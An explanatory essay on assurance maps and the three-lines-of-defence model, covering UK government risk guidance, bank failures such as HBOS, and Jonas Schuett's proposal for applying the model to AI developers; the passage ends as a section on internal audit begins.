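# Assurance mapping and the three lines of defence, from UK government to AI companies

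## What an assurance map is and how UK government bodies build one

An assurance map is a table that shows, for each risk an organisation faces, who checks that the risk is under control and whether those checks are enough. UK government departments draw up these maps to support what they report about themselves to Parliament each year.

*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's guide to risk management, defines a *risk* as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A restaurant chain, for example, aims to feed people without making them ill, and one risk is that it gives them food poisoning. A *control* is anything the chain does to keep that risk at an acceptable level, such as having cooks store chicken below 5°C and write down the fridge temperature twice a day. *Assurance* is evidence-based confidence, given to the people in charge, that the fridge is cold and the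 cooks actually read the thermometer.

That confidence can come from several places, which risk managers sort into three "lines", a scheme that began in banking. The kitchen manager and staff are the *first line*. They do the work, own the risk and run the controls. A manager who reports that the temperature log is complete is giving first-line assurance. A food safety team at head office is the *second line*. It supports the kitchens, visits them and challenges their managers, but it is still part of management. The *third line* is *internal audit*, a permanent unit that is independent of management and examines both the kitchens and the food safety team. It reports to the *board*, which oversees management and receives the assurance but is not one of the lines. The council's food inspector works for a separate organisation, so an inspection counts as *external assurance*.

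Food poisoning would have one row on the chain's map. The row would list the manager's reports, the head office visits, the last internal audit and the council inspection, and end with a judgement on whether together they give the directors enough assurance.

### Why an accounting officer needs one

The accounting officer, usually a public body's most senior official, is the person in government who most needs that verdict. Every central government organisation must have one. *Managing Public Money* (2025), HM Treasury's rulebook for public spending, makes the responsibility personal. The accounting officer signs the organisation's accounts, annual report and governance statement, and answers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee even for decisions made by subordinates or predecessors. The Treasury issued a new edition in April 2026, but none of the revisions listed by govukdiff (2026),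 a log of changes to government web pages, affects these duties.

An assurance map is useful for preparing the governance statement, in which the accounting officer describes how the body governed itself over the year, how it managed its risks and how well its controls worked. The Treasury sets no template, but the statement must include a risk assessment and a declaration of whether the body follows the main principles of the Orange Book, with an explanation of any departure. The evidence comes from across the organisation, including internal audit's annual opinion, reports up the chain of command, records of controls that failed and sometimes whistleblowers. The accounting officer of a large department can't personally test its payroll system or read its firewall logs, so they rely on other people's checks when they sign the statement, and the map records who checked what.

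That signature has mattered more since April 2026. HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a letter to all accounting officers, announced that the Treasury would in most cases let departments approve larger sums themselves and would examine fewer individual cases. Departments and their accounting officers now have most of the responsibility for good spending, so they need to know how good their own checks are.

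### The Treasury's two steps

The method comes from HM Treasury's *Assurance frameworks* (2012), a short guide that is still on the government's website. The current Orange Book quotes the guide's definition of mapping. The Treasury called mapping "an emerging area of activity" at the time and offered the guide's sample tables as a snapshot of good practice.

An assurance map needs an owner before anyone fills it in, and the Treasury gives that role to the accounting officer. It wants someone within management, for instance a governance team, to compile the map, while risk managers and internal auditors advise and supply content. The compilers begin with the biggest strategic risks. Most of what they need is already in the risk register, the organisation's running list of its risks with their owners, ratings and controls. They then add the sources of assurance, and how often and when each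 one reports.

Step 1 is to draw up a grid. The Treasury's example lists eleven risks down the side, such as fraud and error or supply chain resilience, and seventeen sources of assurance across the top. The sources are grouped by line of defence, from business plans and managers' self-assessments to internal audit engagements. A second version of the grid replaces the risks with fourteen processes, such as procurement, health and safety, and grants. The Treasury considers both versions valid and expects each to give a different view. The first is organised around what could go wrong with the organisation's objectives, and the second around its day-to-day work.

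Assurance maps group evidence by line because the kinds of evidence differ in strength. The Treasury concedes in its guide that first-line evidence may lack independence and objectivity; its value is that it comes from people who know the business. This conflicts with the guide's own definition of assurance, borrowed from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which requires an objective examination and an independent assessment. Read strictly, that definition would exclude most first-line evidence. The Orange Book's later definition, confidence derived from objective information, allows a manager's report to count if it is based on facts.

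In step 2 the compilers set each risk or process against the controls now in place and then make two judgements. They rate the controls red, amber or green, and they answer yes or no to the question of whether the assurance is sufficient. A last column holds improvement actions. The Treasury filled in six sample rows, three for risks and three for processes. Here are three of the six, turned on their side and shortened:

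| | Fraud and error | Programme and project delivery | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Operating procedures, training, whistleblowing policy | Project boards, testing of new systems | Security policy and training, incident reporting |
| First line | Management reports on plans to reduce fraud and error | Project management reports | Management assurance, incident reporting |
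| Second line | Checks on compliance with counter-fraud policy | Reviews by the programme office and boards | Compliance reviews, incident reviews |
| Third line: internal audit | Review of counter-fraud policy | Reviews of project management and project risk | None listed |
| Third line: other independent sources | Tribunals, National Audit Office audits | Gateway reviews | Information Commissioner's Office reviews, external accreditation |
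| Control rating | Green | Amber | Amber |
| Assurance sufficient? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Improvement action | None listed | Fit internal audit and outside project reviews together; review how change is implemented | Consider more internal audit, for example on data protection |

(The National Audit Office audits government on Parliament's behalf, the Information Commissioner's Office is the data protection regulator, and Gateway reviews are independent reviews of major projects.)

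The controls on fraud and error look adequate for the risk, and enough people have checked them for the accounting officer to believe this.

Programme delivery and information security are both rated amber, which means there are some areas of concern about the controls, but they need different remedies. In programme delivery, the department has enough evidence to trust the rating. Another review would tell it little, so the sensible step is to fix the controls. In information security, the rating is provisional. Reviewers have found some weaknesses but have not looked widely or deeply enough for anyone to be confident that those are the only ones, or the worst, so the next step is to investigate further.

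The Treasury asks for two judgements because a single score would hide this difference. The two are not wholly independent. According to the guide's key, the colour is based on assurance work already done, so it is less reliable where that work is limited. A green rating next to a "no" should worry an accounting officer more than a well-supported amber, since it means that nobody has found a problem, but the search was limited. None of the six sample rows has that combination.

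The key also contains a fourth rating, for "insufficient information at present to judge" the controls, so the compilers do not have to guess. Without it, they would probably rate an unexamined control amber, and a reader of the map would mistake the lack of information for a moderate problem. Under the Treasury's *Audit and Risk Assurance Committee Handbook* (2025), the committee of non-executives that examines assurance on the board's behalf should similarly tell the board where a risk is well managed, where it is under-controlled and where there is too little evidence to say. The committee should also report where a risk is *over*-controlled, which the traffic-light ratings do not cover, because the body is wasting money it could use elsewhere.

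### Reading a map for gaps and duplicates

A gap in assurance appears as empty cells in a row. The sample row on supply chain management lists performance reports and contract reviews from management, but no independent assurance. The assurance is marked insufficient, and the suggested actions are to consider independent reviews and reports from the department's strategic partners. The customer service row also lacks independent assurance and is marked insufficient.

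Of the six rows, the three marked "yes" are the only ones that list any internal audit work, a pattern the Treasury does not comment on. The examples are invented, and the guide does not require internal audit to look at everything. The Treasury wants internal auditors to rely on the first and second lines where they can and save their own time for riskier areas. Still, a reader who learned mapping from these examples would conclude that management's word alone is rarely enough.

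Possible duplication appears on the map as more than one entry in a row. Internal audit and outside project reviewers both examine programme delivery, and internal audit and the National Audit Office both examine the financial processes. In each case the action is to integrate the two. The Government Internal Audit Agency supplies internal audit to much of government. Its briefing for members of audit and risk assurance committees, *ARAC Effectiveness* (2025), acknowledges that poor coordination between internal and external auditors wastes effort, but adds that the two may cover the same area with different objectives or to different standards. The map alone therefore can't show whether two entries in a row are the same check done twice or different checks on the same subject.

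### The Orange Book's four approaches

The Orange Book is broader than the 2012 guide. It covers the whole of risk management, and its pages on mapping belong to a part that the Treasury added in 2023. They describe four approaches in use across government, which differ in what goes down the side of the table:

- *Principal risks.* The compilers list the few risks that could most seriously damage the organisation's performance or reputation, and decide how much assurance each one needs and from whom.
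- *Processes.* They list the most important business processes instead.
- *Controls.* They list the key controls. This suits an organisation in which one control, such as a limit on who may approve payments, holds back several risks at once and would otherwise turn up in row after row.
- *Risk management activities.* They list the stages of risk management itself (identification, assessment, control, reporting) and ask who checks that each stage is done properly.

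Organisations can combine these. The illustrative table for the first approach is very plain. Turned on its side, with a cross wherever a source provides assurance, it looks like this:

| Source of assurance | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | x | x | |
| Second line | | x | x |
| Third line | x | | x |
| Anyone else | | | x |

All the assurance for Risk B comes from within management. Risk C has plenty of outside assurance but none from the managers who own it, which is odd because they see the controls at work every day. Whether either gap matters depends on how exposed the organisation is, which the Orange Book leaves to judgement. A cross shows only that a check exists, not how good it was or what it found. A table like this therefore covers step 1 of the 2012 guide, but the two judgements in step 2 need information from elsewhere.

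If an organisation has an assurance team, that team usually leads the mapping and normally belongs to the second line. Its members agree the wording of the questions that managers must answer each year, define what good controls and good evidence look like, set the rating scale, report the results to committees and chase improvements. The second line therefore judges whether assurance cover is sufficient, including the cover it provides itself. One reason to have internal audit above it is that internal audit can examine the assurance team's work along with everyone else's.

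The Treasury's Orange Book sets no preferred approach. It leaves accounting officers to decide what works for their organisation, on the ground that public bodies differ too much in size and structure for a standard procedure, but says the choice could make a significant difference to the assurance that a body plans. Government also has functional standards for specialist work such as security or project delivery. Every one of them requires an organisation to have a defined approach to assurance, typically on three levels, as *Using Functional Standards* (2024) explains, but that approach need not include a map.

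The Treasury supplies questions rather than a method. The Central Government's Assurance Directory is a spreadsheet of the standards, codes and guidance that the centre of government expects public bodies to follow, with questions for testing compliance. HM Treasury's *Quick Guide Central Government's Assurance Directory* (2025) describes six parts. The first, which is the recommended minimum, contains 75 questions on the Orange Book. The others go into more detail and include questions on more than forty further codes. The Directory creates no new requirements, but public bodies can use it in mapping as a checklist of what someone in the organisation should be assuring.

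The Treasury revises the Directory each spring and autumn, and published the latest edition, for autumn 2026, on its Orange Book page on 18 November. The main text of the Orange Book has not changed since June 2025. But according to govukdiff, on 29 July 2026 the Treasury deleted four supporting guides, on risk appetite, risk reporting, skills and portfolio risk, because they were out of date. According to the 2025 guide, the second of the Directory's six parts consists of questions about those four documents.

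### Who belongs in the third line

The Orange Book defines the third line more narrowly than the Treasury's 2012 guide, which changes how a map looks. The 2012 guide built the third line around internal audit but also included other independent reviewers, such as regulators. It placed external auditors, chiefly the National Audit Office, outside the three lines, but its own sample rows listed National Audit Office audits under the third line. In the Orange Book, internal audit alone forms the third line, and the National Audit Office, inspectorates, certification bodies and outside reviewers of major projects are all external assurance.

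In the information security row, the third line has entries under the 2012 headings because the regulator and the accreditors count towards it. Under the Orange Book's terms, those entries move to "Other" and the third line is blank. This doesn't change how secure the department is, but it makes visible a gap that the Treasury had to spell out in the actions column. The gap is real because external reviewers don't do the same job as internal audit. A regulator examines what its own duties require, and the National Audit Office reports mainly to Parliament, while internal audit gives the accounting officer an opinion on the whole system of control and can examine any risk in the organisation.

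Officials have not settled on the stricter usage of "third line". The audit committee handbook, which the Treasury updated two months after the Orange Book, still counts accreditation and Gateway reviews in the third line. The *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), which sets out how departments should check their technology projects now that central spending controls have gone, assigns the third level to "independent bodies". Even the Government Internal Audit Agency's 2025 briefing lists the National Audit Office alongside the agency as a third-line provider. Comparing two departments' maps therefore requires knowing what each department means by "third line".

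### How far departments have got

Government bodies can choose how they map assurance, and this freedom has produced very uneven results. For its 2025 briefing, the Government Internal Audit Agency interviewed chairs of departmental audit and risk assurance committees and analysed more than fifty reviews of how well such committees work. The chairs reported that mapping is under-developed in many departments and that some have no formal map. Several described existing maps as only "developing", and complained that the maps had no clear owner and relied on inconsistent frameworks. *ARAC Chairs* (2025), a presentation of the interview findings, adds that smaller public bodies often have clearer frameworks than the large departments.

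This is opinion, and neither document counts the departments with and without a map. But the chairs are meant to use the maps and have no obvious reason to criticise them unfairly. They also see that, without a map, committees depend on whatever management chooses to send. In rare cases this has meant packs of hundreds of pages, and in others a selection of what officials think the committee wants to hear. With a decent map, members could work out which reports to ask for.

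Assurance over contractors is particularly weak. In 2012 the Treasury asked departments to extend the same oversight, in proportion, to outsourced services. But in 2025 the chairs reported that assurance over contractors often ends when the department awards the contract.

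## Where the three-lines model came from, how it fails and what evidence supports it

Nobody knows who first sorted an organisation's risk checks into three lines. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) mentions theories that the idea came from the military, sport or quality control. The written record starts in 1999, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, suggested a similar way to oversee risk. The first explicit mentions probably date from 2003, in a report by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and in a paper by Roman Kräussl.

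The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007-2008, when many risk managers first heard of it. Boards and senior managers had failed to consider the risks in their own strategies, and regulators recommended the three lines as a way to build risk management into the whole firm (Davies and Zhivitskaya, *Three Lines of Defence*, 2018). This was an odd choice, because at least one of the banks that had just collapsed already used the model.

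The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published a version of the model for organisations of every kind in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The revision dropped "of defence" from the name. It describes roles rather than departments, gives the board a role and sets out who answers to whom. It also allows an organisation to combine first-line and second-line roles, but requires internal audit to be independent of management.

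Assurance maps have a separate history. The Institute's Practice Advisory 2050-2 of 2009 described them as a way for heads of internal audit to coordinate their work with that of other checkers. Department of Health guidance from 2003 had already told NHS boards in England to build something very similar, an "assurance framework" listing their main objectives, the risks to each, the controls, the assurance over those controls, and any gaps.

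Two surveys that Schuett cites suggest that the three-lines model is now normal in organisations that have internal auditors. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the Institute's version. This figure excludes respondents who were unfamiliar with the model, so the share among all respondents must be lower. In 2021 Bantleon and colleagues surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and found that 88% had implemented the model, including 96% of those in financial institutions. Respondents to both surveys by definition work where a third line exists, so the results can't show how common the model is among organisations in general. They also provide little evidence of how well the lines work.

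### How each line fails

*The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) traces the model's weaknesses mainly through two banks. UBS of Switzerland lost so much on American mortgages in 2007 that it nearly collapsed. At Société Générale in France, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year before the bank found out.

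The first line has a conflict of interest because banks expect traders and lenders to control risk but have mostly paid them for bringing in profit. Arndorfer and Minto suggest that banks pay smaller bonuses, and only to staff who have met a control objective. They don't say what a bank should pay a trader who follows every rule but makes no profit.

The second line can fail because it is too close to the business or because it knows too little about it. Risk managers may formally report to the board, but they deal with senior management every day, and over time they can come to see things as the risk-takers do. They also tend to be less senior and less well paid than the people they must challenge. At Société Générale, controls flagged irregularities in Kerviel's trades, and back-office and risk staff made several inquiries. He gave them untrue answers, and nobody pushed hard enough to expose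 him because they lacked the confidence or the knowledge to reject his explanations.

Internal auditors cannot examine everything, so they choose what to audit from a risk assessment that they carry out at least once a year. If they misjudge the risks, they will spend the year on the wrong things. Auditors at UBS were right to review the desk that traded mortgage derivatives, and they found weaknesses in its controls. But they took months to finalise the report, and by then it was too late to be of much use.

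Good findings can be weakened before they reach the board. UBS's growing mortgage positions appeared only in diluted form in general reports, so top management did not see how exposed the bank was. Zhivitskaya's 2015 thesis, *The practice of risk oversight since the global financial crisis*, drew on 61 interviews and 17 weeks inside large financial institutions in London. One problem Schuett takes from it is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

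The last weakness comes from having several lines at all, because each group can assume that another has the problem covered. Davies and Zhivitskaya write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Better pay or training for any one line would not fix this, and adding more lines could make it worse.

### HBOS, line by line

HBOS is the best-documented case of a bank that had all three lines and still failed. This large British lender was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, and it collapsed in October 2008. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, investigated the collapse. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) includes extracts from the Commission's findings. The corporate division lost about £25 billion on bad loans between 2008 and 2011, a fifth of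 its loan book. Loans in Ireland and Australia lost another £14.5 billion, and the treasury division lost £7.2 billion. The Commission concluded that these losses would have made the bank insolvent even if it had never run short of funding.

The accountancy firm PwC reviewed HBOS's structure in 2004 and endorsed it, on the condition that the central risk team challenged the divisions rigorously and had "teeth". *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by Britain's two current financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes what happened instead.

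In the first line, HBOS placed risk staff inside each division and tied their pay to that division's results. In practice, the heads of the corporate and international divisions approved large loans in each other's divisions. Each had a reason to be lenient, since they would soon need the other's approval. The credit committees also had to review a very large number of loans.

The second line was a central team called Group Risk. Between 2005 and 2007 it had three directors, none of them a risk specialist. The first came from sales, and senior risk managers had objected to her appointment. By the end of 2005 the three most senior and best-qualified people in risk had left the bank. Group Risk could not veto any decision, and its first director described its role as influence rather than authority. It spent much of its time on Basel II, the new international rules on bank capital. A group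 committee set limits on lending to each economic sector, but typically raised a limit when lending reached it.

Internal audit, the third line, had 171 staff, about 9% fewer than PwC considered normal for such a bank. Of these, 68% held a relevant professional qualification, compared with more than 80% at leading audit departments. Its head reported to the finance director, which PwC saw as a threat to its independence. The regulators also thought it was a mistake to leave credit decisions out of internal audit's work. Internal audit believed that Group Risk or the business had the expertise to judge loans.

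The board heard little of this. The first risk director said that until early 2008 nearly every report on the corporate division, whether from Group Risk or internal audit, described a steadily improving business. A former head of financial and operational risk said the second line was under pressure to agree a position with the divisions before meeting the non-executive directors. Only one of the six people who served on the audit committee in the years before the collapse had ever worked in a bank's operations, and he joined in 2007. Internal audit rated the Basel II project red for eight months running, but the committee's minutes record no real complaint, and a reader would have had to go back through earlier minutes to see how long the rating had stayed red.

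In 2006 an internal audit review at HBOS found "significant overlap" between the second and third lines and confusion over who did what. Another internal review reported much the same problem in 2008. In July of that year, less than three months before HBOS collapsed, Group Risk told the board that the bank's ability to manage credit risk lagged behind the industry's.

### When every cell is full

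There is no sign that HBOS had an assurance map. If it had drawn one up in 2007, the row for credit risk would have had an entry in every cell:

| Source of assurance | Likely entry on the map | What the entry would have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Credit committees and divisional risk staff approve and monitor loans | The bank tied the risk staff's pay to the division's results |
| Second line | Group Risk reviews a sample of approved loans | It tested whether lenders had followed the approval process |
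| Third line | Internal audit reviews controls in the lending divisions | It did not assess the quality of credit decisions |
| External | PwC's reviews, supervision by the FSA | PwC assessed structures and departments; the FSA had turned to risk processes and models |

Almost all the checks outside the lending divisions concerned procedure. Hardly anyone independent of the lenders was asking whether the borrowers would repay. A gap normally appears on an assurance map as an empty cell, but this one didn't show because every checker had left out the same question. Internal audit left it out because Group Risk had an entry in the same row.

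A row with many entries can therefore be more dangerous than one with few, because readers are less likely to ask further questions. The Treasury's sample map has a column for whether assurance is sufficient, but whoever fills it in has to know what each check examined. An entry such as "Reviews a sample of loans" could mean that someone read the borrower's accounts or that someone confirmed two managers had signed a form. They also have to know where the checkers got their information, because if the second line and internal audit both work from the first line's reports, all three entries in the row rest on the same source. A rating also needs a date and a history, since a project that turned red last week is in a different position from one that has been red for eight months.

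In July 2007, fifteen months before the collapse, PwC came close to recommending such a map. It advised that internal audit's plan should clearly identify where other departments were providing assurance, and gave the example of credit risk, which the business thought Group Risk was largely covering.

### A bad model or bad use of it?

*Changing banking for good* (2013), the final report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, drew on evidence from many banks besides HBOS, including evidence about scandals over rigged interest rates and mis-sold insurance. It concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities, staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge people who brought in revenue, and much of the work had become box-ticking.

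The Commission still wanted banks to keep the model, but with the lines properly separate and named non-executive directors personally responsible for protecting the independence of risk, compliance and internal audit. A bank would need its non-executives' agreement to dismiss the head of any of these functions. The Commission also warned that reorganisation alone was very unlikely to work.

Defenders of the model blame the way firms use it. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015), argued that financial firms got poor results because they had adopted the framework half-heartedly. The HBOS evidence partly supports this. The FCA and PRA judged that the bank's model "appeared appropriately designed" and blamed most of the trouble on how HBOS ran it. But the regulators also found that HBOS had arranged its lines to suit its semi-independent divisions rather than to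 control risk, and the Commission called the weakness of Group Risk a matter of "design, not accident". This suggests that the bank's version of the model was weak from the start, though the general model may have been reasonable.

Blaming implementation can excuse any failure, because supporters can credit the model when a bank with three lines survives and say the lines were not real when one collapses. This defence would be more convincing if they specified in advance what proper implementation requires, as the Commission did with its rule on dismissals. Implementation has been slow and expensive even for willing banks. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *The three lines of defence* that HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among many banks that had revised their frameworks, and that placing risk controllers among front-office staff had proved costly. One senior risk manager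 at a large American bank estimated that the model was about 80% of the way to maturity, up from 30% three or four years before.

The Institute's 2020 revision addresses some of the complaints by clarifying the board's role and stating that management and internal audit must coordinate their work, which HBOS's two lines failed to do. But it takes the opposite approach to the Commission on the second line's independence, because it lets organisations combine first-line and second-line roles. That is sensible for a small charity that can't afford a separate risk department, but in a bank like HBOS it could justify the arrangement that made risk staff too close to the lenders.

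Other critics want more lines. Arndorfer and Minto would make external auditors and bank supervisors a fourth line and have them share information with internal audit. *Beyond the three lines of defense* (Vousinas, 2021) proposes five lines for financial institutions, again including external audit. A different scheme, the Five Lines of Assurance, counts top executives and the board among its lines.

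HBOS shows both the appeal and the limits of a fourth line. The bank's auditor, KPMG, told the FSA that governance at HBOS was good and the framework better than elsewhere, but it also had concerns about culture and controls in the corporate division. Closer contact between the two might have led the FSA to pursue those concerns. But both were already involved, and they mostly relied on people inside the bank. According to the Commission, the FSA also took too much comfort from reports by third parties. Calling it a fourth line would not have made it examine the loan files itself. Arndorfer and Minto themselves warn that wider disclosure could change how those who must disclose behave, and that more information does not necessarily improve control. Davies and Zhivitskaya object that extra lines would over-complicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want another restructuring.

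The Five Lines of Assurance comes closer to addressing the main cause of the HBOS failure. The Commission placed primary responsibility on the chairman and two successive chief executives, who had pursued rapid growth from the beginning. The three lines are meant to inform and protect a board that wants to control risk. They are much less useful when the board's own strategy is the main risk and the risk director reports to the chief executive carrying out that strategy. But if the board becomes a line, someone still has to check the board, and in a bank only shareholders and regulators can do that.

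### The evidence

Researchers have hardly tested whether the three-lines model reduces risk. Schuett looked for good studies of the question and found none. Davies and Zhivitskaya called the model's effectiveness "untested", and Power, Ashby and Palermo wrote in 2013 that it was "not based on any clear evidence".

The closest thing to a test of the model is a 2022 study by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi of the 500 largest companies in Denmark. Firms that adhered more closely to first-line and second-line practices tended to perform better financially. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since profitable firms can afford more risk managers. Financial performance is also a poor measure of safety. HBOS's profits grew by double digits in all but one year up to the end of 2006, while it was making the loans that later ruined it.

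There is more research on internal audit, which is only one of the three lines. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company is a good design because it removes many differences between firms. But auditors tend to pick the riskiest units, where risk has the most room to fall even without an audit. The study also relied on managers' perceptions, which can be wrong, as when the directors of HBOS perceived improvement.

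*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists further studies linking internal audit to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. Together, the studies make it plausible that a competent audit department is worth having, but they cannot show that an organisation gains anything from arranging its other checks into a first and second line, or from coordinating all three lines on an assurance map.

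The gap in the research is understandable. Nobody can randomly assign banks to have a second line. The Institute also designed the model to be flexible, so two firms that both claim to follow it may have little in common, and a study that pooled them would average good versions with bad ones. Schuett treats the model's popularity as weak evidence for it and the scandals at firms that used it as weak evidence against it. Popularity probably deserves less weight than the scandals, because regulators told banks to adopt the model, so its use by banks doesn't show that it works. The scandals are inconclusive too, because nobody has counted the disasters that the model prevented where it worked.

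## Jonas Schuett's proposal to apply the three lines to AI companies

Despite the lack of evidence, people have proposed the three lines for new purposes. In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) proposed that the British government use them against extreme risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Eight small units inside departments would form the first line, including an AI unit in the business department. A government chief risk officer would lead the second line, and an independent institute outside government would be the third. Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, about half for the three lines and half for the first improvements. He also submitted a version of the plan to a parliamentary inquiry. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) then recommended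 a chief risk officer at the head of an office that would both set standards and audit preparedness, two jobs that Ord had kept separate. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a minister telling the Lords that the government had chosen not to create a new body, though it had set up a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office. Markson's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a different government also declined to create an independent preparedness body, which the Covid inquiry had called its most important recommendation.

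Schuett's paper of December 2022 asks how companies that develop and deploy AI could put the three lines into practice, and how far this would reduce the risks from AI. He wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. GovAI's staff page, *Jonas Freund*, now lists his work under that surname. Schuett considers whose job it is to find out, for example, whether an AI model could help a criminal write malware, and whose job it is to check, but he doesn't cover how to assess such risks. He is mainly concerned with harm to people and society, whereas corporate risk departments mostly worry about lawsuits and bad publicity.

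Schuett's proposal covers large technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, and medium-sized research labs, in which he included DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI has since become too large for that category. The distinction still matters for younger companies, because in 2022 the large companies already had risk and audit departments and the labs mostly did not.

### Who does what

| | Large technology company | Research lab |
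|---|---|---|
| First line | Product managers, up to the chief technology officer | Research leads, up to the chief scientific officer |
| Second line | Existing risk, legal and compliance teams, with wider duties | Legal and compliance team, plus a new risk team or staff from other teams |
| Third line | AI specialists within the existing internal audit team | A new internal audit team, or at least one person |

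The people who build the AI are the first line. Responsibility starts with the senior researcher in charge of a project at a lab, or the manager of a product at a technology company. If AI is only one component of a product, as Google's speech generator WaveNet was in Google Assistant, the person leading work on that component is responsible for its risks. The managers of broader areas come next, and a single executive is at the top. Schuett usually advises against splitting the responsibility between several executives, because each would feel less responsible.

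First-line staff look for risks, estimate how likely and how serious they are, and reduce them. They might train the model further on carefully chosen text, or keep it on the company's servers to control who uses it. They also report the results to the board.

A legal team belongs to the second line if it only advises, but to the first if it has the power to decide. The chief risk officer is accountable for the whole risk management process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett suggests that the second line judge whether the process works by tracking figures such as the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the share of staff trained. None of these would mean much alone, since a company that identifies few risks may be safe or may not be looking very hard.

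Internal audit, the third line, would "supervise the supervisors" and report to the board's audit committee. The auditors could check compliance with the law, search for risks that nobody has listed, or examine a particular model. They could also hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to see whether the first two lines missed anything. They would also look for ways around the company's own rules, such as how a researcher might dodge a required assessment of a project's effect on society. Schuett would let an ethics board share this work if it were independent of management but still part of the organisation.

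A lab could meet Schuett's minimum by appointing one auditor. The auditor would have to understand both auditing and advanced AI, and be willing to tell the board that the chief scientist was wrong.

### Why the safety team is not the second line

Many AI companies already have safety, ethics, policy or governance teams that think about the harm AI could do. Schuett generally advises against using these teams as the second line because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, though he accepts that they could do the work. If a company uses them anyway, he suggests that it run workshops to explain their wider duties.

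This is a weak reason for important advice, because if safety researchers just don't know that risk management is their job, someone can tell them. A better reason, which Schuett does not give, is that people who design a safety measure should not be the ones who judge whether it works.

Leaving these teams out also makes it harder for the second line to challenge researchers. Risk staff at Société Générale lacked the knowledge to reject Kerviel's explanations of his trades. A corporate risk manager who has spent ten years on litigation would be in much the same position when a research lead explains why a worrying test result doesn't matter. Schuett wants the second line to have technical expertise, including how to build more truthful language models, but people with that expertise mostly work in the teams he would leave out.

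Schuett's advice is easier for a large technology company to follow because it can add AI to the duties of its existing risk department. He prefers this to creating a separate AI risk team, since two teams could each leave a risk to the other. A lab with no risk department must either create one or give the work to people in other teams. In a small lab, the safety and policy staff are likely to be best able to do it.

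### Would it reduce the risks?

Many teams at an AI company deal with risk, but some risks can still go unmanaged. A risk may be too diffuse for any team to own, two teams may each assume the other is handling it, or the person responsible may lack the time or knowledge to manage it. Schuett argues that the three lines would close some of these gaps by giving everyone a defined role and having internal audit look for what the others missed.

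Schuett cites the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, against the objection that companies have already dealt with their biggest risks and that any remaining gaps are rare and minor. The database includes several cases rated moderate or severe, but he has no data on how many of the incidents came from gaps in coverage, and he admits that the connection is speculative.

He also considers whether able and willing staff matter more than an organisation chart, and replies that a company needs both. That claim is too strong, since good staff can notice a gap without the three lines. The lines can also create gaps, as they did at HBOS, where internal audit left credit decisions to others. To prevent this, a company also needs a record of who checks what, such as an assurance map, which Schuett does not propose.

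Schuett finds another argument more convincing, that the three lines would expose practices that look good on paper but don't work. A company might search for risks with a single checklist, forget that someone could steal a model before its release, or enter a score on the wrong line of the risk register. Internal auditors would look for such failures and report them to the board.

One objection is that these failures matter little, because companies are careful when the stakes are high and assess their most advanced models at length before release. Schuett would not want to rely on this, and the weak checks on HBOS's corporate lending support his caution. Some companies might also object that they already have staff who do what internal auditors do. Schuett replies that, as far as he knows, these staff are not independent of management and their main job is not to test the company's risk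 management.

This argument is persuasive, but it supports internal audit rather than the full three lines model. Auditors could find the faulty checklist just as well in a company that did not separate its first line from its second.

Schuett also argues that internal audit would give the board a source of information besides the executives it is supposed to oversee. The board can replace the chief executive or block a partnership with the military, but it gets most of its information from those executives. External auditors could also inform the board, but Schuett points out that they may lack context, that companies may refuse to show them unreleased research, and that they see the company only at one moment. He wants boards to have both internal and external audit.

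Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors often step in too late or side with management. Schuett replies that this is not inherent in internal audit but depends on the people involved and how the company sets up the function. Supporters of the three lines defended the model in much the same way after the banking scandals. Schuett tells AI companies to take measures against the problem but does not specify which ones.

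### What Schuett does not claim

Schuett is unusually willing to talk down his own proposal. He lists four side benefits and has doubts about all of them:

- The three lines could save money by removing duplicate checks. He thinks people overstate this benefit, and for catastrophic risks he would rather have too many checks than too few.
- A company might look more responsible. But most people, including most of its employees, have never heard of the model, so he expects only a few regulators and courts to notice.
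- Risk managers from other industries might be easier to hire, since they would know the structure. He doubts that it would change many people's decisions about a job.
- Lenders might offer better terms, as they tend to do for companies with a recognised risk management framework. He expected no meaningful effect on labs in 2022, but thought this could change as they borrowed more.

Schuett also acknowledges that his main argument is theoretical and depends on "abstract plausibility considerations". Better studies of banks would not settle the matter, because AI companies do more research than most firms and their technology has a wider range of uses and therefore risks. He asks other researchers to test his claims through case studies, interviews or surveys, and warns that confidentiality will be a major obstacle.

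### The later case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett concentrates on the third line. He starts from five problems in governing frontier AI:

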